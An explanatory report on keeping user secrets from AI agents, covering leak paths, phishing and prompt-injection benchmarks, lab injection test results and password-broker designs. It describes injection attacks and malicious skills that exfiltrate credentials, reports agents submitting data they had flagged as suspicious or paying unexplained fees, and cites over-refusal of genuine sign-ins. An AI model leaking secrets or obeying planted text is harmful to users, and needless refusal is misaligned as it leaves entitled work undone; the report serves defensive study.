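# Designing credential and payment delegation so AI agents cannot leak user secrets

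## How agents use secrets and how secrets leak

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it browse the web, call tools and act for a user. People use agents to sort email, pay bills, shop and write software. Many of these tasks need a secret, a value whose disclosure would harm the user, such as a password, a one-time code, a card number or a passport number. Credential and payment delegation is the part of agent design that determines who holds the secret while the agent works and what the agent can do with the access the secret gives.

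As a running example, suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel room for at most €300, and the agent finds one for €240. To book it, the agent has to sign in to the user's account on the hotel's site, enter a passport number and pay by card. A safe way to do one of these things often doesn't help with the other two.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who let Claude models operate a desktop, describes the cycle. The developer's application sends the model the user's request and a list of available actions, such as taking a screenshot, clicking at a coordinate or typing a string. The model replies with one or more of those actions. The application carries them out on a machine that the developer controls and sends the results, including any screenshots,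 back to the model, which then picks its next action. The cycle repeats without the user's involvement until the model returns no more actions or the application reaches its limit on the number of rounds.

The model never touches the hotel's site directly. It works from its context: the instructions, web pages, screenshots and results of earlier actions that it can read. In Anthropic's sample code, the application adds every reply and result to a list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model each round, so a password that enters the list is sent again in every later round. Typing also exposes the password. The typing action takes the literal string as its input, so the model must write the password out, and any program that records the model's actions records the password too.

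In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that programming languages, type systems and access controls regulate where data can go in conventional programs, but that in an agent, data flows freely from any untrusted input to any output. Once the passport number is in the context, it can turn up in a search query, in a form on the wrong site, in the address of a page the agent opens, or in the notes that some agents keep between sessions.

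The context also goes to whoever runs the model, usually another company. Anthropic warns users that Claude can see anything visible on the screen during computer use, including other people's documents. According to *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for a product it has since withdrawn, the company kept screenshots until the user deleted the chat and then removed them within 90 days. A limited number of staff and contractors could view them, for example to investigate abuse. The product took no screenshots while the user had control of the browser to type a password, but this did not protect a card number that the agent itself entered.

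### Four kinds of secret

It helps to sort secrets by what the party at the other end actually needs.

| Kind of secret | Examples | What the receiving party needs | In the hotel booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Password, one-time code, session cookie | Evidence that this is the account holder | Signing in to the hotel account |
| Permission | API key, access token | Evidence that the caller may do this | Only if the agent books through the hotel's programming interface |
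| Means of payment | Card number, security code | Assurance of getting the money | Paying €240 |
| Facts | Home address, passport number | The value itself | The passport number |

The secrets in the first three rows are needed only for what they make possible. The hotel needs a card number only to collect €240, so a different number that works for one purchase would do as well. A passport number has no such substitute because the hotel needs the real one, so a designer can only try to keep it from the agent.

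A session cookie is a value that the browser stores after a sign-in and sends with each later request to identify the user. Anyone who copies it can often skip the sign-in. An API key or access token does a similar job for programs that call a service directly. Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it, but a sender-constrained token works only with a private key that belongs to one client, so a thief who copies the token alone can't use it. If the agent is that client, it can still act on the account more than once, which *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls reusable authority.

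### Five ways out

A secret can leak through a fake site, prompt injection on a real site, other software on the same machine, logs and screenshots, or a recipient that was supposed to have it.

The fake site is ordinary phishing with the agent as the victim. Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) built a set of these sites to test agents in *CredLeakBench*. The fake addresses use one changed letter, a look-alike character, the right name under the wrong suffix, or the brand's name in front of somebody else's domain. Some of the pages ask for the password first and then for more personal records on a second "verification" page. The pages don't have to tell the agent to ignore its instructions, because the agent is already trying to sign in to the hotel and typing the password is the obvious next step on a page that looks like the hotel's sign-in page. All seven models they tested fell for this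 at least some of the time.

Prompt injection is text in a page, email or tool result that the model takes as an instruction or premise and acts on against the user's interest. It works even when the site is genuine. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the fix for SQL injection won't work for prompt injection. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command, and programmers prevent this by passing commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no separate place for data. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C thinks it quite possible that this flaw will never be fully fixed.

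The attacker does not need to own the site, either. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls indirect prompt injection the primary new threat to browsers with built-in agents, and lists user reviews and embedded third-party content as places it can appear. A guest review on the hotel's own page would be enough. OpenAI's help page described a similar case, in which an agent looking for a restaurant reads a malicious comment, fetches a password reset code from the user's Gmail and sends it to the attacker's site. An agent can send a secret just by opening a link. If the URL contains the secret, the attacker's server receives it with the request. Chrome therefore allows the agent to open a URL generated by the model only if that URL is known and public.

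A third way secrets leak is through other programs on the user's machine, and agents have added a new kind of program, the skill. A skill is a downloadable package of written instructions and code that adds an ability to an agent. Many skills run directly on the user's computer, where they can read whatever the agent's process can read, including files of stored keys. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace, searched their code for places where credentials could escape, and ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox with dummy credentials. They judged 83 to be malicious, including one that advertised weather forecasts but sent the user's credential file to an attacker. Skills can also leak secrets through carelessness. One wrote a private signing key to a temporary folder that any program can read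 on most Unix systems.

In the same sample, carelessness was far more common than malice. A further 437 skills leaked credentials through negligence. Of the 1,371 separate faults in them, 1,007 were cases of exposed output, mostly debugging messages that the developer had forgotten to remove. Such a message does little harm on a programmer's own screen, but an agent's software captures printed output and puts it into the context, so a skill that prints an access token gives the model the token. These figures are not a count of thefts, because some of the faulty skills only exposed secrets that developers had left in their own code, and a token in the context still has to get out. Injected instructions can get it out. In the sandbox, 237 skills that had otherwise behaved normally leaked credentials once the researchers planted hostile instructions in the content that the skills processed.

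Secrets can also leak through the intended recipient. The real hotel, given the real passport number, may keep it for years, pass it on or lose it in a breach. When software from 1Password, the maker of a password manager, signs an agent in, the website and any script running on the page have the submitted values, which 1Password lists among the risks it accepts. An agent may also disclose a document to another recipient by sending it to an online translation service. Zhou and Zhang (2026) stress in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that permission to read something does not include permission to send it on. A design can reduce what a recipient gets but cannot ensure that the recipient handles it honestly.

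### Disclosure, misuse and the confused deputy

All five paths end with a secret in the wrong hands, but an attacker can also do harm without learning the secret. Yu and colleagues call the first outcome extraction, where the attacker obtains the secret or something derived from it, and the second misuse, where the attacker gets the service to do something the user did not authorize. For example, a coding agent might hold a token for GitHub, the code-hosting service. If hostile text in a project's documentation steers the agent into publishing private code, the attacker has misused the token, even if only the agent ever sees it.

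An agent that never sees a password can still misuse the account. On 25 August 2026 OpenAI added a sign-in form to the cloud browser that ChatGPT Work uses to carry out tasks. The user types the password and any second-factor code into the form, and OpenAI says that the model does not see them and that the company does not store them. The session stays open for later tasks, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that the cookie left behind is enough to get into the account without the password or code. In the hotel example, an agent with such a session cannot reveal the password, but it can still cancel next month's trip, change the email address on the account, or book a non-refundable room in the wrong city for €290, which is under the ceiling.

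Preventing disclosure is still worthwhile, because an attacker who has the password can use it later from another machine. An attacker who can only steer the agent needs it to be running, signed in and reading the attacker's text.

This kind of misuse is called the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates customers' code, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in that same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records. The compiler was acting for both the company and the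 customer, with some authority from each, and had no way to indicate which authority it was using for which file.

An agent signed in to the hotel's site is in much the same position. It has the user's authority over the account and reads text from anyone who has posted a review. Hardy's remedy was what he called a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it, so that the customer's output could go only where the customer had access. David C doubts that anything comparable will fix the model itself, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises putting ordinary, non-AI checks on what the agent's actions can do, and keeping language models away from tasks where the remaining risk is too high. Anthropic and Google both train their models to resist injection and scan incoming pages for it. Both also concede that attacks can still get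 through, so the model should not be the only safeguard between a web page and a password.

### Two designs

In a judgment-based design, the agent holds the secret and the model decides where it may go. This is the easiest design to build. Anthropic's guide tells developers who need Claude to log in to put the username and password in the prompt, but warns that logging in raises the risk from prompt injection. The method needs no cooperation from the website and no extra software, and it can handle unusual sign-in pages. Its safety depends on the model spotting every fake site and every planted instruction because, as Ahmed and colleagues put it, delegating the task also delegates the decision about who is entitled to the information. Yu and colleagues call the general pattern "authorization by exposure". By contrast, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users never to paste passwords,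 security codes or payment details into the conversation.

In a brokered design, a component outside the agent, called the broker, holds the secret and uses it at the agent's request. The broker might be a password manager or a program that sits between the agent and the network. With 1Password's integration for Claude, the agent asks to sign in to a site, the user approves, and 1Password fills in and submits the form while the agent stops reading the page. The agent learns only whether the sign-in worked. A broker can also become a confused deputy if it fills in whatever page the agent names, so 1Password fills in a login only on a page that matches the website saved with it. It won't fill in a page at a look-alike address, however convincing the page is. In the hotel booking, this keeps the password out of the agent's context. The passport number is harder to keep out, because the hotel's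 confirmation page may display it, and the agent's next screenshot would then add it to the context.

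## How often models send secrets to the wrong place

The safety of a design that relies on the model's judgment depends on how often the model sends a password to the wrong page. In 2026, several research groups measured this by building fake sites, giving agents invented secrets and recording what the agents submitted. The leak rates ranged from about 2% to 93%. Much of the spread comes from what the user asked for, what the model could check the page against, and which models the researchers tested.

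### Fake and genuine sign-ins in pairs

In CredLeakBench, Ahmed and colleagues paired each phishing case with a genuine one for the same service, keeping the style of request and the instructions to the model the same. The genuine cases are needed because an agent could avoid every leak by refusing every request. The researchers invented 15 services, such as banks, shops and health providers, and made up passwords, card numbers and medical records for the accounts. The agents worked in a simulated browser that showed them the address, text and form fields of each page. A leak counted only when a submitted value matched one of the invented secrets, regardless of what the agent said it had done.

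The researchers tested agents in two situations. In one, the user names a service, gives a link and asks the agent to sign in. The link is fake in 256 cases and genuine in 256. In the other, the agent holds all the user's account data and only has to sort an inbox. One message leads to a sign-in page, which is fake in 128 cases and genuine in 128. The table's last column comes from a separate test, described later, of whether the agent could find the real site after encountering a fake link.

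| Model | Leaks when asked to sign in | Genuine sign-ins not done | Leaks when sorting an inbox | Genuine requests in the inbox not done | Found the real site instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% | 27.7% |
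| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% | 8.2% |

These figures somewhat understate how often the models leak secrets, because they include runs in which the researchers had added security advice or a checking tool. Without added guidance, as a first version of a product might well run, the leak rate for requested sign-ins ranged from 31.2% for Sonnet 5 to 86.5% for Qwen3.5-9B. On fake sites with a second "verification" page, agents also filled in identity and financial details.

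Every model leaked less when nobody had asked it to sign in. Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, but it also left 88.3% of the genuine requests undone. Ahmed and colleagues count any genuine case in which the agent submitted no form as a false refusal. That label is a bit harsh for the inbox, where the user wanted the mail sorted and an agent does no harm by leaving a real account notice for its owner. Still, because the agent hardly ever signed in, its low leak rate is little evidence of how well it tells a real site from a fake one.

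### What fooled the models

Besides the four kinds of fake address described earlier, the benchmark includes four cues: a bare numerical address, a page with one company's branding on another company's site, a certificate warning before the login form, and an unencrypted connection to the correct host name. The stronger models sent the password by far most often when the connection was unencrypted. Sonnet 5 did so in 87.5% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 90.6%.

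A password sent this way goes to the right host name, but anyone on the network path can read it. It is debatable whether that is as bad as typing it into a stranger's site. Without that cue, Sonnet 5's rate drops from 19.9% to about 10%, Opus 4.8's from 31.2% to about 23%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 49.9% to about 44%. The rates for the two small open models barely change.

Opus 4.8 leaked secrets in 43.8% of cases where the fake address had the wrong suffix, and in 9.4% of cases where it had one changed letter. This is probably because a misspelling looks wrong on its own, whereas a model can't tell that a hotel's address should end in .com and not .net unless it knows the real address.

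General advice to act safely did little to reduce leaks on requested sign-ins. GPT-5-mini's leak rate went from 71.9% to 70.3%, and Opus 4.8's rose from 46.9% to 53.6%. Leaks dropped sharply when models were given the official domain and told to compare it with the page's domain before entering anything. The rate fell to 22.4% for GPT-5-mini, 12.5% for Sonnet 5 and 12.0% for Opus 4.8. Most models also completed more of the genuine sign-ins. GPT-5-mini left 25.0% of them undone without help but only 1.6% with it. Reducing leaks therefore does not always increase refusals, since much of the refusing came from models that had no way to check the domain.

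One in eight phishing cases used an unencrypted connection to the correct host name. A model that compared host names perfectly but checked nothing else would therefore leak in 12.5% of cases, almost exactly the rate at which Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 still leaked. Llama-3.1-8B leaked in 71.9% of cases, even though its context contained the right answer and an instruction to use it. A broker such as 1Password uses ordinary code to compare host names.

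### What caution costs

The user's wording affected the results almost as much as the official domain did, but cautious wording usually left more genuine requests undone. When the request was neutral, GPT-5-mini leaked in 59.9% of phishing cases and completed every genuine sign-in. When the user asked it to check the link first, it leaked in 9.4% and left 46.9% of genuine sign-ins undone. Gemini 3.6 Flash's leak rate fell from 56.2% to 18.8%, and it refused no genuine requests. In the inbox, cautious wording kept the leak rates of the five commercial models at or below 3.1%, but they left between 95.8% and 100% of genuine requests undone.

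A written rule for handling secrets had equally uneven effects. The researchers told models that hold a user's data to enter it only on the account's own official domain, and supplied the domains. For GPT-5.6 Luna sorting an inbox, the rule cut leaks by 31.3 percentage points and raised the share of genuine requests completed by 46.9 points. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, it cut leaks by 10.5 points but lowered the share completed by 56.3 points. The rule's wording didn't show which model would respond well, so a developer who relies on such a rule has to test it on every model.

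An agent that refuses a fake link still has to handle the bill if the bill is real. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 672 phishing messages about genuine pending tasks, where the agent could find the real site's address in the account record or an older email. An agent succeeded if it sent the right password to the real site and nothing to the fake one. The best model, GPT-5-mini, succeeded in 27.7% of cases and leaked in another 10.4%. It succeeded much more often when the account record contained a full sign-in address (38.1%) than when an old email gave only a domain (17.3%).

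Opus 4.8 never leaked a secret in this test, but it also never reached the real site. In 722 of 768 runs it flagged the message instead. That is good behavior when the user reads the flags, and arguably better than signing in unasked, but the bill goes unpaid if the user handed over the inbox before a two-week holiday.

### Sign-ins that nobody asked for

Unlike CredLeakBench's first situation, in which the user wants a login, *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks that don't need one. The researchers copied 80 web pages, added a notice that made signing in look necessary, and had agents carry out 1,175 ordinary tasks on them. The simulated attacker controlled the page and the login form but did not know the task, the model or the agent's software. On average, agents opened the false login page in 93% of runs and entered the user's (invented) personal data in 86%. Every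 page succeeded at least once within nine attempts against each model.

The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all old by the end of 2026, so the 86% is a poor guide to current products. The study also had no genuine logins for comparison. The pattern among the models may hold for longer than the numbers. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 finished the form most consistently once they began treating a login as necessary, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 more often stopped halfway or returned to the original task. Guo and colleagues conclude that being better at completing tasks can make an agent easier to steal from. Warnings in the user's request, warnings in the agent's standing instructions and a supervisor that reviewed its actions all reduced the leaks, but none stopped the attack.

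*I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* (Roy, Halder and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that notices something odd will stop. Its benchmark, Scammer4U, has 91 scam sites and 10 harmless counterparts. Each agent carried a profile with highly sensitive values such as a Social Security number, a payment card and a password. With no privacy guidance, at least one of these values reached the attacker in 54.5% of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5, 61.0% with GPT-5 mini, 82.3% with Llama 4 Scout and 93.1% with Gemini 3 Flash. The rate on the harmless sites was 0%.

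Roy and colleagues then added a one-line privacy reminder, a phishing checklist, or an instruction to stop and reflect before each submission. The average leak rate fell from 72.7% to 62.4% with the reminder, 51.9% with the checklist and 49.4% with the instruction to reflect. They had decided beforehand to call such prompts sufficient only if one of them cut leaks by 30 percentage points, and the largest drop was 23.3. Even with the instruction to reflect, agents submitted sensitive data in 35.9% of sessions where their reasoning had described the site as suspicious, compared with 66.1% where they had voiced no suspicion. One Llama agent handed over the card and only then reported that it strongly suspected a scam. The researchers conclude that a defense has to intercept the submission itself, outside the control of the model's reasoning.

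Newer models do much better with credentials, at least on some tests. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam sites in 26 languages and tested six models on them: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8 Flash, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The share of cases in which the agent was deceived ranged from 11% for Luna to 35% for DeepSeek. Agents complied in 28% of cases with scams aimed at getting a payment, but in only 2% with scams aimed at getting credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

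The 2% figure is not a reliable estimate of the current leak rate for passwords, because the same model can do much worse on a different benchmark. GPT-5.6 Luna fell for 6% of the credential phishing in ScamWorld, but leaked in about half of the requested sign-ins on fake pages in CredLeakBench. This is probably because Wu and colleagues made sure that every scam site in ScamWorld showed a sign of the fraud before the agent's final action, while in CredLeakBench the address is often the only clue. An agent facing a good copy of the hotel's sign-in page would be in the harder situation, as in CredLeakBench.

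Agents now stop more often when they notice a risk, but some still carry on. In 45% of the cases where a scam deceived an agent in ScamWorld, the agent had first named a specific risk. Most of the agents that raised a concern said they continued because of the user's request. Some treated a spending limit as approval for fees the user had never heard of. In the hotel example, an agent with a €300 limit might pay an unexplained €50 "activation fee" on a €240 room because the total is still under the limit. A supervisor that reads only the agent's messages would miss many such cases, since the concern often appeared only in the model's reasoning.

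### Prompt injection in the laboratories' own tests

The fake sites in these studies are mostly made to look like ordinary steps in a task. AI companies mainly test attacks that use planted instructions, and they publish the results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Gray Swan, a security firm, runs some of these tests. The figures below are for specific models and test conditions.

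| Model | Test | How often the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with extended thinking | 17.8% at one attempt; within 200, 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 5.5% within 15 attempts |
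| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan | 2.8% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan | 2.6% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | 0% in 129 scenarios |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 2.87% |

The Opus 4.5 row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 rows come from VentureBeat. The remaining Claude figures come from a later report by The Decoder on the Opus 5 system card. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's result as a robustness score, and the 2.87% is 100% minus that score. The tests differ in their attacks and in what counts as one case, so these results don't support ranking OpenAI's model against Anthropic's. The two sets of Gray Swan figures may also use different attacks.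 Anthropic has since released newer models, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews a November system card with a section on injection.

The drop from 5.5% to 2.0% on one test is real progress, and Anthropic reports that Opus 5's biggest improvement over Opus 4.8 in its agent safety tests was in resistance to injection. Some attacks could still succeed in the browser, despite the zero in that test. Attackers don't choose their attacks at random, but even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in twenty.

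A model can also do well on injection tests and still send secrets to a fake site, because a fake sign-in page needs no planted instruction. Anthropic described Sonnet 5 as more robust to injection than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet 5 still sent secrets to the wrong place in one out of five requested sign-ins.

### What repetition does to a small rate

An agent that works for a user all year will encounter more than one bad page. If the chance of a leak in each encounter is p, and encounters are independent, the chance of at least one leak in n encounters is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At Sonnet 5's leak rate of 19.9%, the chance over five encounters is 1 − 0.801^5, or 67%. At the 1.8% leak rate of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 when sorting an inbox, the chance over fifty encounters is 1 − 0.982^50, or 60%.

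Encounters are independent if the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of a leak in the next. That may be roughly true of fifty unrelated phishing pages, but it is wrong for fifty tries with the same page. Suppose a model always leaks on one page in five and never on the rest. Five pages picked at random give about a 67% chance of at least one leak, but five visits to one random page give only 20%, because the later visits repeat the first result. Models seem to behave partly like this. Sonnet 5's leak rate for requested sign-ins was the same, to within a tenth of a point, in all three of the researchers' runs, which suggests that it leaked on largely the same pages each time.

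Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. So for repeated attacks on one model, the formula is close at first and then overstates the risk, presumably because in some test scenarios every attack tried fails.

This is less comforting for a company that runs the same model for a million people. A page that reliably fools the model for one user will probably fool it for the others, so many users could lose passwords at once. The agent has to reach such a page first, and most sign-ins are on real sites. If one sign-in in a thousand landed on a phishing page and the agent leaked the password on 19.9% of those, it would lose a password about once in 5,000 sign-ins. One person might never notice that rate, but a service handling a million sign-ins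 a day would lose about 200 passwords daily. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and a designer would need to replace it with a measured rate.

### The case for relying on the model

The main reason to let the model decide, despite these numbers, is that its judgment can be applied on any site, including those no broker supports. A rule that releases a password only to a saved address doesn't cover sites the user has never visited, and people want help most on new sites.

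A model can also catch harm that a fixed rule would let through. Many of the scams in ScamWorld ask for money on a site whose address correctly identifies it. Wu and colleagues describe a rental page that takes a deposit for a private owner and states that the deposit does not count toward the rent. The address matches, the connection is encrypted and the amount may be under the user's limit. Agents stopped and warned the user in 75% of all encounters with scams. Only 3.2% of those warnings relied on the address alone, so the models mostly detected signs that an address check would miss.

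When the researchers asked agents directly whether a site was a scam, the agents identified 97% of the scam sites, including nearly all of those that had deceived them during a task. Adding a sentence to the user's request saying that some websites may be scams reduced deception by 24 points in the three models tested, and lowered task completion on genuine sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible had almost no effect.

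Models keep getting better at resisting injection. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, and Opus 5 has since beaten it. The *LoginTrap* figures come from models that few people still use, so they are not a good reason to dismiss judgment-based designs.

Attackers improve too. A test set is fixed once researchers publish it, while an attacker can privately try variations against the current model and put online only the one that works. Anthropic tries to allow for this by testing its browser extension against an automated attacker that combines many techniques. Those techniques are already known to be effective, so a low score is weak evidence about how the extension would handle a new one. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, and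 that Claude for Chrome was among the targets. PromptArmor's benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security and so has an interest in finding such attacks, but a single working attack is enough to show that a model is not immune.

A further decline in the published rates would not make the password safe either, because an attacker needs only one success to get it. Ordinary code can compare the hotel login page's address with the saved one and get the answer right every time, so a model that gets it wrong even 2% of the time is a poor replacement. The model's judgment is useful for deciding whether a fee at the hotel's checkout is a trick, because that question has no exact answer and the only other check may be the user.

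## Signing in to websites without showing the agent the password

Most websites still expect a person to type a username and password into a form, so a broker has to type them for the agent. It must make sure that the page belongs to the right site and that the model isn't reading it at that moment. 1Password has published a detailed account of how its integration with Claude does this. Cohen and Culea (2026) announced the integration in July in *1Password for Claude*, and Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes it as a beta for paying Claude users on Macs.

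### How the password reaches the page

The user first pairs the Claude desktop app with the 1Password desktop app. 1Password checks the app's code signature, which identifies its publisher, and rejects any program that isn't Anthropic's. Each new agent session gets its own cryptographic keys, and the sender of every later request must prove it holds them, so another browser extension can't pose as Claude.

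In the hotel booking, the sign-in goes like this:

1. Claude reaches the hotel's sign-in page and asks 1Password for a login, naming the site and perhaps giving a reason.
2. 1Password finds matching logins and shows a prompt in its own desktop app. The user can approve with a fingerprint, choose a different login or refuse.
3. The desktop app sends the approved login to 1Password's browser extension over an encrypted channel. The program that relays the messages between them can't read them.
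4. Claude stops reading the page. If the page matches a website saved with the login, the extension fills in the username, password and any one-time code, and submits the form.
5. The extension checks that the form went through. If it didn't, the extension erases everything it filled in.
6. Claude learns whether the sign-in worked and starts reading the page again.

Claude can see the title of the login, the username and the saved websites, but not the password or the code.

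1Password treats the agent's request as untrusted because an attacker may have influenced it. It uses the request only to search for logins and displays it as plain text. If a planted instruction makes Claude ask for the hotel login with a convincing reason, and the user approves in a hurry, the password still goes only to the hotel's site. The user decides whether the agent should sign in, and the software checks the site's address, which people often misread.

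An approval lasts until the agent session ends. The extension keeps the login encrypted in memory during the session, for up to nine hours, so the agent could presumably have it refilled without prompting the user again. 1Password also relies on Anthropic's Claude app to report its sessions accurately, and the pause in step 4 appears to rely on Anthropic's software too, because one browser extension can't normally stop another from reading a page.

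### Matching the address

The strictest rule for a broker is to release a password only when the page's origin (its scheme, host name and port) exactly matches the saved one and the scheme is HTTPS, which encrypts the connection. The table applies this rule to the eight cues that Ahmed and colleagues used in CredLeakBench. Its answers are inferred from their definitions of the cues, because they tested models, not password managers.

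| Cue | Example | What differs from the saved origin | Does the rule stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One changed letter | meridian-reenue.example instead of meridian-revenue.example | Host name | Yes |
| Look-alike character | A health provider's name with one letter replaced by its double | Host name | Yes |
| Wrong suffix | kestrel-credit.invalid instead of kestrel-credit.example | Host name | Yes |
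| Real name in front of another domain | orchard-market.example.sso-gateway.test | Host name | Yes |
| Bare numerical address | 203.0.113.122 | Host name | Yes |
| Branding on another company's site | A Brightpath Academy page on a different host | Host name | Yes |
| Unencrypted connection | The correct host over plain HTTP | Scheme | Yes |
| Certificate warning | The correct host, with a warning before the form | Nothing | Only with a certificate check |

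Comparing the page's address with the saved one stops seven of the eight cases. The exception is a page with a certificate warning, which a browser shows when it can't confirm that the server is entitled to the host name. An impostor on the network may be answering in the real site's place, and the comparison can't detect this because the address is correct. The broker therefore also has to refuse any page whose certificate the browser has not accepted, even if someone has clicked past the warning. A broker that compared only host names would also fill in the password over an unencrypted connection, the same mistake that the strongest models made.

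An exact-match rule will sometimes block the real site. If the hotel moves its sign-in page to a new host name, the broker won't fill in the password until the user saves the new address. Accepting every host under the hotel's domain avoids most of these refusals, but then an attacker who takes over one badly secured host there can collect passwords. If the broker instead lets the user approve the new address during a task, a fake site can get the password by persuading the user to approve it. It is safer to make the user add the address in the password manager, away from the agent.

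The broker also has to get the address from the browser, not from the agent. This is hard because a page can contain a form from a different site. In an older advisory, *Princeton's CITP Research*, 1Password warns that browsers offer only imperfect ways to determine the origin of a given part of a page. For this reason, it has always required some action from the user before filling in a form. Even a perfect comparison doesn't protect a user who first saved the login on a fake page, because the saved address is the fake one.

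### Other ways to keep the password from the model

1Password first offered this kind of filling in October 2025 for Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for agents in the cloud. *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* (Wang, 2025) explains that the 1Password extension runs inside the remote browser and receives the login from the user's device through an encrypted channel. 1Password (2026) announced in October 2026 that it was building similar connections with Meta, OpenAI and others, although users of some agents still had to join a waiting list.

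The simplest alternative is to hand the browser back to the user, as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent did at login pages. This needed no special software, but the user had to check the website's address. A password manager on the user's computer normally couldn't help, because the user's own browser was at OpenAI's address while the hotel's page was open in OpenAI's remote browser. The user had to copy the password across by hand, as people do on phishing sites. Putting the password manager's extension inside the remote browser, as Browserbase and 1Password do, restores the automatic address check.

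*How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords*, by Copes, compares further options for developers who build their own agents. With Browser Use, an open-source library, the model writes a placeholder such as "x_pass", and the library replaces it with the real password when it fills in the page. Bitwarden, another password manager, published an early version of its Agent Access SDK in March 2026. The SDK asks the user to approve each request, then gives the login to the agent's process as environment variables, named values that a running program can read.

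| Method | Who or what enters the password | Who or what checks the address | How the model could still see the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password for Claude | 1Password's extension | The extension | The pause or the clean-up fails |
| User takes over the browser | The user | The user | The page still shows it when the agent resumes |
| Browser Use | The library | The library, using a pattern that the developer writes | The developer leaves screenshots on |
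| Bitwarden Agent Access SDK | A program that the developer chooses | That program, if the developer adds a check | The program prints or passes on its variables |

In Copes's example for Browser Use, the pattern accepts any host under an airline's domain instead of requiring an exact match. The developer's script also holds the password as plain text. Bitwarden's method works for programs as well as websites, but it is risky with a coding agent. Such an agent can often run a command that lists its own environment variables, which would put the password in its context.

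### One-time codes and passkeys

Many sites ask for a one-time code after the password. An authenticator app calculates the code from a key K that it shares with the site and the current time t in seconds:

code = truncate(HMAC(K, ⌊t / 30⌋)) mod 10⁶

An authenticator app computes each login code from the current time and a secret key it shares with the site. It uses HMAC, a function whose output nobody can predict without the key. The site does the same calculation and checks that the codes match. A stolen code stops working within a minute or so, but a thief with the key can produce valid codes indefinitely. A broker should therefore keep the key and release only the current code.

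A one-time code does not stop phishing by itself. A fake page can collect the password and the code and use both on the real site before the code expires. If 1Password fills in the code, its address check protects the code as well. A broker can't calculate a code that the site sends by email, though, and an agent with access to the inbox may read it. Keeping the password and the key in one vault is also a risk, because someone who gets into the vault has both.

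A passkey is a pair of keys that replaces the password. The private key stays on the user's device or in a password manager, and the site has only the public key. At sign-in, the site sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the site verifies the signature. The browser makes a passkey available only to the domain it belongs to and includes the page's origin in the data that the device signs. A look-alike hotel site therefore can't use the real hotel's passkey, and the real site would reject signed data containing another origin. The model also has no secret to type or read back.

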